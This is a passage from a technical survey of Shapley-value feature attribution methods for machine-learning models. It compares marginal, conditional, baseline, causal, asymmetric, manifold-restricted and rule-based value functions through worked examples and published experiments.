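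Janzing and colleagues conclude that the shap package already computed the right quantity, although Lundberg and Lee had presented it as an approximation to the conditional expectation. On this view, researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately, as Aas and colleagues did, make it worse.

The argument's last premise is the most open to dispute, because someone may want to know what an applicant's rent reveals about the score, not how changing the rent field would affect it. The argument also doesn't specify whose forms the tester should alter. Altering everyone's forms measures how this applicant's income affects the score of a typical application, which can differ from its effect on the applicant's own score if the model is not linear.

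Janzing and colleagues computed both kinds of Shapley value for linear models, using simulated data and recordings from smartphone sensors, and the marginal values were closer to $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. This doesn't settle which kind an explainer should approximate, because for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value. The comparison is therefore circular, as are the experiments that treat conditional values as the truth.

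### A forerunner from 2016

Janzing and colleagues say their ideas were already present, at least implicitly, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick. It proposed measuring an input's influence by replacing it with a random value. Its main example is the moving company that Merrick and Taly later adapted, whose classifier approves 20% of female applicants. Replacing every woman's gender entry with a random one doesn't change the number of women approved, but replacing their weight-lifting ability in the same way increases women's hiring by 20%. So the classifier relies on lifting ability rather than gender, although gender is strongly correlated with both lifting ability and the decisions. This matters legally because a company may be able to defend a test of lifting ability as a business necessity.

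Formally, the influence of input $i$ is

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i),$$

where $Q$ is whatever the analyst wants to explain and $X_{-i}U_i$ is the original input with a random value $U_i$ in place of feature $i$. $Q$ can be one person's chance of approval, a group's approval rate or the difference between two groups' rates.

Replacing one input at a time often has no effect. If a lender requires both a guarantor and a deposit, changing one entry can't help an applicant who has neither. Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of the 19,537 people in a census dataset, every input had zero influence when replaced alone. They therefore replace sets of inputs and use the Shapley value to average the influence each input adds.

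Their sets contain the inputs to replace, whereas a coalition contains the inputs to keep. The Shapley values are the same either way, because every order of replacing inputs is the reverse of an order of restoring them.

Merrick and Taly describe this method as drawing each absent feature separately from its own distribution, but Datta and colleagues, in their definition for sets, draw the absent features together. The difference can change the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with the data of Example 2, where the two features are always equal. If the explainer draws absent features together, the average output is 1/2 and each feature gets 1/4. If it draws them separately, the average output is 1/4 and each feature gets 3/8.

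Separate draws also create more unrealistic inputs, because they break the correlations among the absent features too. Even so, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated this variant the clearest of those in its study. This clarity is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanations are accurate.

### One fixed reference input

Datta and colleagues also allow constant replacement values. For example, an explainer can replace person A's inputs with person B's to explain why the two got different decisions. This gives the baseline value function, which needs only one model run per coalition and no data distribution.

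Sundararajan and Najmi favour this function, partly because of how it treats unused features. Their Dummy axiom is about the model $f$, while Shapley's original axiom is about the value function $v$. It requires that a feature get zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Baseline Shapley values satisfy this because the two inputs in the marginal contribution

$$f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}, x'_{\overline{S \cup \{i\}}}) - f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$$

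differ only in feature $i$. If the model ignores that feature, every such difference is zero, and so is their average. Averaging over many baselines preserves the zero, so the property also holds for marginal Shapley values, whatever the reference distribution.

The signs are also easier to interpret. In the model $100x + y$, where $y$ records whether the applicant has a guarantor, the conditional function gave one applicant $-7.9$ for having a guarantor. Under the marginal function, the same applicant gets $+1/3$, and an applicant without a guarantor gets $-2/3$, because two thirds of the people in the data have one.

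These properties are part of the uniqueness result that Sundararajan and Najmi prove for baseline Shapley values. They translate an explanation into the problem of sharing the cost of a service among its users, which economists had already studied. They first shift and rescale each feature so that the baseline becomes zero and the case has no negative values. They then write the model as the difference between two functions that never fall as a feature rises. Each function defines a cost-sharing problem, and an existing theorem shows that only one way of dividing the costs satisfies the axioms. The result is stronger than Shapley's theorem alone because the axioms restrict how the explanation relates to the model.

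The choice of baseline affects whether features that the model treats alike get equal values. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and the case is $(2,2)$. If 90% of people have a 2 for the first feature and 50% for the second, the marginal Shapley values are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats both features alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. With the baseline $(1,1)$, both features get 1. Neither result is wrong, because the first comes from comparing the case with the population and the second from comparing it with a particular input.

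For a linear model, using the average input as the baseline gives the same values as the marginal function. For a nonlinear model, the output at the average input generally differs from the average output. The average input may also be impossible. In Example 2 it is $(1/2, 1/2)$, an applicant with half a savings account.

Baseline Shapley values are also easy to misread. Sarpong and Commey describe the interventional version as the change in the prediction from forcing a feature to its baseline value. This is correct, apart from the sign, for a model that adds up a separate term for each feature. But for the lender who requires both a guarantor and a deposit, removing the guarantor lowers the output by 1, while the guarantor's Shapley value is 1/2.

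### A different question for each reference

Merrick and Taly show that the marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values over the reference distribution. Each baseline explains the difference between the case and one reference input, so the references determine what the explanation compares the case with. Merrick and Taly argue that the user should choose them deliberately. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ probably wants a comparison with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay in the class.

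The idea was tested on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, too high for approval. The table shows how much each feature added to the predicted risk in two comparisons.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
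| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average risk of the reference group | 0.14 | 0.05 |

In the second column, debt, credit score and income account for about a third of the gap. From the first column, the applicant would conclude that these features had nothing to do with the rejection. The first comparison includes other rejected applicants, who do little to explain why this applicant missed the threshold.

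Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using the baseline to leave out features that an applicant can't change. If the reference applicant is the same age as the rejected one, age gets zero and all the credit goes to features such as education or savings. This produces more useful advice. But although a feature that the model ignores always gets zero, the applicant can't conclude from a zero that the model ignores age.

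Averages can also hide an important feature when its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day contributed only 3 on average to a prediction of 210 rentals. Yet Merrick and Taly found that it had the largest contribution, positive or negative, in over 60% of the comparisons with single reference hours.

In a model that predicts high incomes, education contributed $-0.01$ for one person, averaged over all references. When Merrick and Taly grouped the references by the explanations they produced, education contributed $-0.47$ against one small group and $+0.08$ against a larger one. Over half of the comparisons in the average were with another group, which resembled the person so closely that no feature contributed more than 0.02.

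Some reference distributions lead to comparisons that hardly anyone would ask for. In one example from Merrick and Taly, the person whose prediction was being explained had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data. When they drew every feature uniformly from its range, nearly all the references had capital gains, so that feature received an attribution of $-0.79$, almost the whole explanation.

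### Replacing inputs in Example 2

In Example 2, half of the data are at $(0,0)$ and half at $(1,1)$, and the case to explain is $(1,1)$. To find the marginal value of $x_1$ alone, the explainer sets $x_1$ to 1 and takes $x_2$ from the data. Half the time this gives the real input $(1,1)$, and half the time it gives $(1,0)$, which never occurs in the data. Model C returns 1 for the first and 11 for the second, so the value is their average, 6.

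| | Model A: $x_1$ | Model B: $x_2$ | Model C: $x_1 + 10x_1(1-x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 1/2 | 6 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 1/2 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | −2.5 |

For model C, $x_1$ adds 5.5 when it joins first and 0.5 when it joins second, for an average of 3. Feature $x_2$ adds 0 when it joins first and $-5$ when it joins second, for an average of $-2.5$. The conditional function gave each feature 1/4 in all three models.

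Each marginal value averages the values from comparing the case with each reference separately. Against the reference $(1,1)$, every feature gets zero, because the reference and the case are the same. Against $(0,0)$, the values are 1 and 0 for model A, 0 and 1 for model B, and 6 and $-5$ for model C, so the marginal values are half of these. The models differ only in what they return for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which no applicant has, so the explanations differ only because the explainer ran the models on those inputs.

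For models A and B, a programmer would want this, since the values identify the column that each formula uses. For model C, an applicant would learn that having $x_2 = 1$ lowered their score by 2.5 points, although the model never gives a real applicant more than 1 point.

### The objection from inputs that never occur

Features in real data are seldom exact copies of each other, but replacing them still creates strange inputs. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention retired children and people who finished school before they were born. They argue that a model must extrapolate to such inputs, which makes the explanations unreliable, and they name SHAP among the affected methods. The criticism applies to SHAP's marginal version, not to the conditional one that Lundberg and Lee first defined.

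Most of the resulting inputs can be unrealistic. In Example 1, people with an income of 2 pay an average rent of 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and only about 2% of them pay less than 0.4. When the explainer keeps the income of 2 and draws a rent from the whole population, about 66% of the resulting inputs have a rent below 0.4. These inputs do no harm in a linear model that ignores rent, but a more flexible model may behave differently on them.

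Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested how much replacing inputs can distort results. They studied global measures that shuffle one column of the data and record how much the model's error grows. These measures differ from Shapley values, but both run the model on inputs that combine one person's value with another person's remaining features. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, such a measure runs it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

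They simulated an outcome that depends on ten features through a linear formula, so the right ranking was known. Features 1 to 5 all had a coefficient of 1, and only features 1 and 2 were correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the measures ranked features 1 and 2 above the other three for both random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear models. Larger datasets removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

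A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a random forest. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 points where the outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ was correlated with $x_1$ but had no effect. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training points in the same leaf. Almost no training points have a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, so a leaf that covers this corner must include points from outside it. In some trees, those points have a similar $x_1$, and the prediction is about right. In others, they have a similar $x_2$ but a low $x_1$ and a low outcome, so the prediction is too low. The forest averages the two kinds of tree, so its prediction in this corner depends on $x_2$.

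Neural networks failed differently. The predictions of a hundred networks trained on such data varied far more from network to network away from the data than close to it. An explanation that uses predictions away from the data may therefore depend on the random details of a training run.

### Whether off-data behaviour belongs in the explanation

Defenders of the marginal function reply that such behaviour is part of the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the marginal approach as true to the model because it queries the model on any input, even an implausible one. Hooker and Mentch count credit for $x_2$ as an error because $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome, but their forest responds to $x_2$ in the empty corner. If the user wants to know what the forest computes, some credit for $x_2$ is correct.

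A tester would have seen the risk in model C from the marginal values of 3 and $-2.5$ before the bank redesigned its form, but not from the conditional values of 1/4 and 1/4.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* acknowledges that replacing inputs can produce impossible combinations, such as a person under 16 with a driving licence, but attributes the problem to sparse data or to models that extrapolate badly. It therefore presents the problem as practical and at least partly fixable.

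This fits the random forest better than it fits Example 2. In Example 2, the data distribution and all three formulas are known exactly, so more data would not change the values. Model C also doesn't extrapolate badly in any obvious sense, because an applicant who can't exist has no correct output. The marginal values are still a poor guide to what distinguishes one real applicant from another. Marginal and baseline scores can misrepresent how a model behaves on real cases. Sarpong and Commey note that Aas and colleagues had this concern about risk management, where strongly correlated features can get implausibly large values.

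So the reply works only if the user is asking about the program rather than the people it scores. It is also weaker for a neural network, because nobody chose what the network returns for inputs outside the data distribution. Some newer value functions restrict the replacements to realistic inputs, but they require a model of the data.

### Absent words and absent pictures

In tabular data, an explainer can replace a feature's value with one from the same column in another row. This is harder with text, because the fifth word of one sentence seldom makes sense as the fifth word of another. Explainers for text and images therefore often replace features with a fixed baseline, and the choice of baseline determines what it means for a feature to be absent.

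In their 2025 study of models that answer questions about videos, Pollard and Wray represent an absent frame as a black one, with all its pixels set to zero, and an absent word as a blank space. The model still receives a video of the original length. They use whole frames and whole words as features because they consider these the smallest units that carry meaning for a person.

In five of the six models they tested, the video as a whole contributed less than an equal share compared with the question and the answer options. They conclude that the models make too little use of video. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from replacing absent frames with black ones. Neighbouring frames often show nearly the same scene, so using a copy of a neighbour instead would probably reduce the video's contribution further. A model might also react to the black frames themselves, since ordinary videos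 don't contain them at random intervals.

A feature that already equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, whatever its role in the model. With a black baseline, replacing a completely black patch in a photograph of a black cat changes nothing, so the patch gets no credit even if the model recognises the cat by its colour. Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that baseline Shapley values require pictures that mix black pixels with original ones, while Integrated Gradients with the same baseline only darkens the whole picture.

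The size of the features matters too. Pollard and Wray describe PixelSHAP, a 2025 method that groups the pixels belonging to one object, as well as earlier work that uses image patches. An object is a more natural unit than a square patch, but if an explainer blacks out exactly a dog's pixels, the silhouette may still look like a dog, so the model can respond to an object that is supposed to be absent.

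In text, the effect of a blank depends on the word. Blanking "film" in "The film was not good" leaves a broken but still negative sentence, while blanking "not" makes the sentence positive, so "not" gets credit for reversing the meaning. Using a neutral reference sentence, as Chen and Guo did in 2026 to explain a financial classifier, avoids the gaps but measures every word against the neutral wording. One could also fill a gap with words that are likely given the rest of the sentence, which amounts to using the conditional function. This might replace "film" with "movie", and "film" would then get almost no credit because the rest of the sentence already shows what kind of word is missing.

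## Value functions that use causes or stay near the data

An explainer that replaces inputs freely can run the model on people who can't exist, while one that uses conditional expectations gives credit to features the model ignores. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several ways to avoid one or both of these problems. Each needs either knowledge of which features influence which others or a description of which inputs are realistic.

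### Intervening in the world rather than in the program

If an employer raises an applicant's salary, the applicant's bank balance will probably rise too. The marginal value function leaves out that rise, because it changes only the income field on the form. The causal value function includes it:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

Here "do" means setting the present features in the world, so that any features they influence also change. Features they don't influence keep their usual distribution. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Tom Heskes and colleagues, introduced this function for explaining models. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. Age affects seniority because older employees have had more time to gain it, but seniority doesn't affect age.

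In Example 1, the score is three times the income, and the applicant's income is 2 and rent is 1. Any coalition that includes income has a value of 6. The value of rent alone depends on why income and rent are correlated.

| Reason for the correlation of 0.8 | Expected score if someone sets the rent to 1 | Income's Shapley value | Rent's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent influences income | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
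| Income influences rent | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A third factor influences both | 0 | 6 | 0 |

All three rows fit the same data and model. The first row might describe a city where expensive districts are close to well-paid jobs. Moving someone to such a district raises their expected income by as much as learning their rent would, so the row's values equal the conditional ones. In the other two rows, changing the rent does not change income, so their values equal the marginal ones.

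Rent gets 1.2 in the first row even though the model never uses it. This credit is indirect, because rent affects the score only by changing income. Income's 4.8 is direct, because it comes from the model's response to its income input. Bucur (2025), a co-author of *Causal Shapley Values*, presents separating direct from indirect credit as a benefit of the method and recommends it for explaining the causal process behind the data. If a bank wants to know only which fields its formula uses, the indirect credit is a distraction.

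*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to a real outcome $Y$ instead of a model's output and calls the results do-Shapley values. In its example, a video streaming company wants to know how sales calls, discounts and reported bugs contribute to keeping customers. The company can't compute how customers would respond to chosen inputs, as it could with a model, so it has to estimate the effects from its records. When $Y$ is a model's output, do-Shapley values explain that model.

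Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only measure with four properties:

- The contributions add up to the total effect.
- A variable that has no causal effect gets zero.
- Two variables with the same effects get equal contributions.
- The contributions of any subset add up to roughly the effect of setting that subset, with the smallest possible weighted squared error.

Each property already refers to the effects of interventions, so the theorem is useful for measuring those effects. But it gives no reason to prefer them when the goal is to know what a feature reveals about the score.

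The causal function can also give the model off-data inputs. In Example 2, suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal because $x_2$ determines $x_1$. Setting $x_1$ to 1 doesn't change $x_2$, so half the time the input is $(1,0)$, which is impossible. Model C returns 11 for that input, and the causal Shapley values are 2.75 and $-2.25$, almost as extreme as the marginal values of 3 and $-2.5$.

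### Letting causes join first

One can also leave the value function alone and change the average. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but allow only orders in which known causes join before their effects:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where $w(\pi)$ is the same for every allowed order and zero for the rest. If rent influences income in Example 1, rent must join first. It gets 2.4, and income gets the remaining 3.6. If income influences rent, the values are 6 and 0. If a third factor influences both, neither has to come first, so both orders count and the values are 4.8 and 1.2. The causal function gives 6 and 0 in that case.

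The method gives up the symmetry axiom and keeps the other three. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is too strict when one feature determines another. In Example 2, having a savings account leads to an account number on file, so one might want all the credit to go to having the account. Placing that feature first gives values of 1/2 and 0 instead of 1/4 each. But all three models get these same values, including model B, which reads only the account number. The method moves credit towards causes, which may not be the features the model uses.

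Asymmetric Shapley values can reveal influences that ordinary Shapley values spread over many features. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict high incomes and had age, sex, native country and race join before the other eight features. Averaged over the dataset, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and it gets credit for that information when it joins before them.

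Reversing the order, so that an effect comes before its cause, shows what the cause adds once the effect is known. Frye and colleagues simulated a university that admits 62% of men and 38% of women, only because more women apply to the more competitive department. In a second simulation, men also benefit from referrals that the data don't record. With department placed before gender, gender's asymmetric Shapley value was zero in the first simulation but not in the second. Ordinary Shapley values would generally be nonzero in both. An auditor who uses this test must first decide that the choice of department is a legitimate reason for unequal admission rates.

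When features are measurements over time, their order is known. Frye and colleagues also explained a model that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. When the calculation added earlier steps first, the values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because later steps added little new information. Ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten across the recording.

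*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) applies asymmetric values to data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Its model predicts relapse-free survival from genes, tumour stage, age, sex and tumour site. Accuracy is measured by the C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. The full model reached 0.754 and a model without the genes reached 0.731, which makes the genes look almost irrelevant. The table divides up the 0.254 by which the full model beats guessing.

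| Features | Ordinary Shapley value | Genes before tumour stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, sex and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Leaving out the genes makes predictions only slightly worse because tumour stage carries much of the same information. If genes influence the stage, they can reasonably get some of its credit. However, van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading these values as causal effects without further assumptions. The value function is still conditional, so the genes can also get credit for being correlated with age, sex or tumour site.

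### Giving credit to arrows instead of features

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to both asymmetric and causal Shapley values. With asymmetric values, a cause always joins before its effects, so it gets no credit for what it adds once they are present. With causal Shapley values, an effect can join before its cause and get credit for a value that partly came from that cause.

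DAG-SHAP treats the arrows of a causal graph as the players in the Shapley game. An edge intervention fixes the value that one feature passes along one arrow and leaves all other arrows unchanged. An arrow into a feature must join the coalition before the arrows out of that feature. A feature's attribution is the sum of the Shapley values of its outgoing arrows.

Suppose the bank's model returns 1 if income and balance are both high and 0 otherwise, and that income influences balance. Four of the bank's ten applicants are high on both, so the average output is 0.4, and an explanation for any of those four must account for the 0.6 difference between their output and the average. The causal graph has arrows from income to balance, from income to the output and from balance to the output.

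| Order in which the arrows join | Credit to income | Credit to balance |
|---|---|---|
| Income→balance, income→output, balance→output | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Income→balance, balance→output, income→output | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Income→output, income→balance, balance→output | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.17 |

In the middle order, the model receives the high balance before the high income. Half of all applicants have a high income, so the expected output at that point is 0.5, and the applicant's own income raises it to 1. Asymmetric values exclude this contribution and are 0.40 and 0.20, while causal Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.15.

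The differences are small here, but Sun and colleagues report large ones. On simulated data with four features, the edge method's mean absolute error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal Shapley values, 58.75 for causal ones and 78.92 for asymmetric ones. They made the benchmark themselves by splitting each cause into several copies with one outgoing arrow each, and adding up the copies' values. The edge method is based on the same idea of splitting a feature by its arrows, so the benchmark favours it. The results show that the calculation matches its definition, but not that a user should want credit divided this way.

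### What a method near the data must give up

Other proposals try to make explanations depend only on how the model treats realistic inputs. Example 2 shows that no such method can both give zero to unused features and make its attributions sum to the difference between the case's score and the average. Model A ignores $x_2$ and model B ignores $x_1$, but the two agree on all real data, so the method must give them equal explanations. If it also gives zero to unused features, both features get zero in both models. But the case scores 1 and the average is 1/2, so the attributions would have to sum to 1/2.

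So no method can guarantee all three of these properties:

- Models that agree on the data get the same explanation.
- Unused features get zero.
- The numbers add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.

The marginal function violates the first property and the conditional function violates the second. A new value function can violate a different property, or violate one less severely, but more data or better estimation won't remove the conflict between the properties.

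### Weighting outputs by how common the input is

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* changes what the numbers add up to. Its joint baseline method multiplies each model output by the data density $p$, which measures how common an input is:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}}).$$

An output of 11 on an input that never occurs then counts as zero. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline in Example 2, only the full coalition has a nonzero value, $1 \times 1/2$. Each feature gets 1/4 in all three models, although the case scores 1 point more than the baseline.

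If someone alters the model, but the size of the change times the density never exceeds some small amount $\epsilon$, then no coalition's value under this function changes by more than $\epsilon$. The baseline and conditional functions lack this robustness guarantee. The paper also proves that this is the only value function that satisfies its axioms, which treat the model and the density alike. For example, a feature is certain to get zero only if it affects neither the model nor the density.

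The drawback is that the method explains $f(x)p(x)$ rather than $f(x)$. In Example 1, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline, income gets 0.068 and rent gets 0.062. These add up to 0.131, which is the applicant's score of 6 multiplied by a density of 0.022. Rent gets nearly half the credit because an income of 2 is much less common with a rent of 0 than with a rent of 1. Taufiq and colleagues give a more extreme example, with two independent normal features and the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$, so the only feature the model uses always gets zero credit.

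The main experiment tested whether someone could hide a bias. The researchers trained a network on census data that favoured one sex, then retrained it to reverse the effect of sex when inputs were unrealistic. The two networks made the same prediction for over 99% of the test data. After retraining, the average value for sex turned negative under the marginal and baseline functions and fell by more than half under two versions of the conditional function. It fell only slightly under the joint baseline method.

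A second experiment, on photographs, shows the drawback. The researchers deleted the pixels with the highest values and measured how quickly the result fell. Lower numbers mean a faster fall.

| Quantity measured after deletion | Joint baseline | Baseline | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output times density | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Output alone | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |

The joint baseline method was best at finding pixels that affect the product, but the ordinary baseline method was better at finding those that affect the model's output. An applicant who asks about the score wants to know what affects the model's output.

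### Discarding unrealistic replacements

Taufiq and colleagues keep the model's output as the target and restrict the inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a region that contains the realistic inputs. The explainer replaces the absent features as the marginal function does, throws away every input that falls outside $\mathcal{Z}$, and averages the outputs for the rest. If a causal graph is available, the explainer can instead draw the replacements as the causal function does.

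For Example 1, we can take $\mathcal{Z}$ to be the smallest region that contains a chosen share of applicants, which is an ellipse around the average.

| Value function | Income | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| ManifoldShap, region with 95% of applicants | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| ManifoldShap, region with 99.9% of applicants | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Marginal | 6 | 0 |

Rent gets some credit because the explainer discards more low incomes than high ones when the rent is 1. The incomes that remain are above average, so setting the rent to 1 seems to raise the expected score. A larger region discards fewer incomes and brings the values closer to the marginal ones.

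ManifoldShap guarantees that changes to the model outside $\mathcal{Z}$ don't affect the explanation, but to do this it drops the guarantee that unused features get zero. That guarantee still holds if $\mathcal{Z}$ limits each feature separately, as in "income below 3 and rent below 3", but such a region can't exclude unlikely combinations like a high income with a very low rent. In Example 2, the only realistic inputs are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and ManifoldShap gives 1/4 to each feature in every model, as the conditional function does. ManifoldShap therefore works best as a compromise when features are only moderately dependent.

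Taufiq and colleagues tested it on a model that returns $x_1$, using data in which $x_1$ and a second feature, $x_2$, have a correlation of 0.85. They then made the model respond strongly to $x_2$ outside the region that holds 99.9% of the data. The table shows how often each method ranked $x_2$ as more important than $x_1$ in 500 cases.

| Value function | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
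| Marginal | 0% | Over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

On the original model, this mistake occurred in more than 30% of cases with the conditional function and in about 20% with a version of the joint baseline method. On the altered model, ManifoldShap had the lowest rate. The ranking counts as a mistake only if one treats the original model's marginal values as the truth, and someone who wants to measure information would not treat them that way.

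A test on the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida is closer to a real audit. The classifier used only race for realistic inputs. For unrealistic ones, it used two invented columns correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first. The marginal and conditional functions both ranked an invented column first more often than race. The marginal function did so because of the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, and the conditional function did so because of the correlation.

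### Using relations that hold exactly

Some unrealistic inputs break a rule that a database already contains. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a loan model that uses an applicant's age and life stage, where each age belongs to exactly one stage. Replacing a 35-year-old's life stage but not their age can produce someone who is 35 and "older". RelShap collects such rules from the database and the data and allows only replacements that satisfy them, so when age is present, life stage is fixed too.

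Lee and colleagues tested this with a predictor that returns 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else, plus a term based on life stage that applies only when age and life stage contradict each other. They then measured how many coalitions led to contradictions.

| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

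RelShap ranked age first however large the extra term was, while the other methods sometimes ranked life stage first. The test favours RelShap, because the only difficulty built into the predictor involves the rule that RelShap enforces. But the problem is common, since between 64% and 74% of the coalitions in ordinary calculations on nine datasets broke at least one rule of this kind.

RelShap assumes its rules are correct, and Lee and colleagues note that accidental rules in a small dataset would affect the explanation. One of its modes also looks up records in the original tables, so if only one applicant is 35, that age determines the applicant's employment and spending, and age can get credit for both. The conditional function has the same problem when every value in its table is unique.

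### When the graph or the density is wrong

The causal methods require knowing how much of a correlation is causal, which often can't be determined from the data. Suppose that in Example 1 rent influences income, but a hidden factor such as family wealth also influences both. If rent's influence and family wealth each account for half of the correlation, setting the rent to 1 raises the expected income by only 0.4, and rent's attribution is 0.6 instead of 1.2. With a different split, it could be any value between 0 and 1.2. Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values can be calculated from ordinary records if no chain of hidden common causes links a variable to anything it directly influences. Family wealth breaks this condition, but an analyst can't tell that from the records alone.

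Asymmetric Shapley values require less causal knowledge than causal Shapley values. Van de Wiel and colleagues chose them partly because causal Shapley values would have required them to know why genes are correlated with age, sex and tumour site, which is often unknown in clinical research. They only had to assume that genes come before tumour stage. Frye and colleagues also stress that partial knowledge is enough, but they warn that assuming a wrong causal relationship cancels the benefit, and they advise asking an expert to check each assumed relationship. In Example 1, reversing the arrow changes rent's asymmetric value from 2.4 to 0.

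The density-based methods can fail in a less visible way. The joint baseline method requires an estimate of how common each mixed input is, and mixed inputs mostly fall where data are sparse. Its developers estimate the density with a classifier that separates real inputs from mixed ones, so the classifier's errors affect the explanation. ManifoldShap only requires determining whether an input is inside the region, and Taufiq and colleagues found it much less sensitive to errors in the estimated density, but someone still has to choose the region's boundary. In Example 1, widening the region from 95% to 99.9% of applicants cuts rent's credit by more than half, and nothing about the applicant or the model determines which boundary is right.

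## Estimating each quantity, and what common software computes

A program has to compute its value function from a model and a finite table of data, and the number it prints may belong to a different value function from the one in the manual. This has been true of SHAP from the start. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation and then simplified it in two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \;\approx\; f\bigl(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr).$$

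The first step assumes that the features are independent. The optional second step assumes that the model is linear, so the program needs to run the model only once per coalition, with the absent features set to their averages. When only the bank applicant's income is present, the first step changes the value from 76 to 70. The second step leaves it at 70 because the bank's model is linear. Model C in Example 2 breaks both assumptions, and its Shapley values change at each step.

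| Quantity computed for model C at $(1,1)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| After assuming independence | 3 | −2.5 | 1/2 |
| After also assuming linearity | 1.75 | −3.75 | −2 |

The last row has a different sum because model C returns 3 for the average input $(1/2, 1/2)$, although its average output is 1/2.

KernelSHAP usually takes the first shortcut. DeepSHAP, which passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network, takes a version of both. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, but this claim fails even for a network with one ReLU unit, which turns negative numbers into zero. For $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(2, -1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the backward rule gives 2 and −1, while the baseline Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5.

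### The two modes of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees and for ensembles that sum the outputs of many trees, using the trees' structure to avoid going through every coalition. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. For 500 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, that is about 1.2 million steps, whereas 50 features form about $10^{15}$ coalitions.

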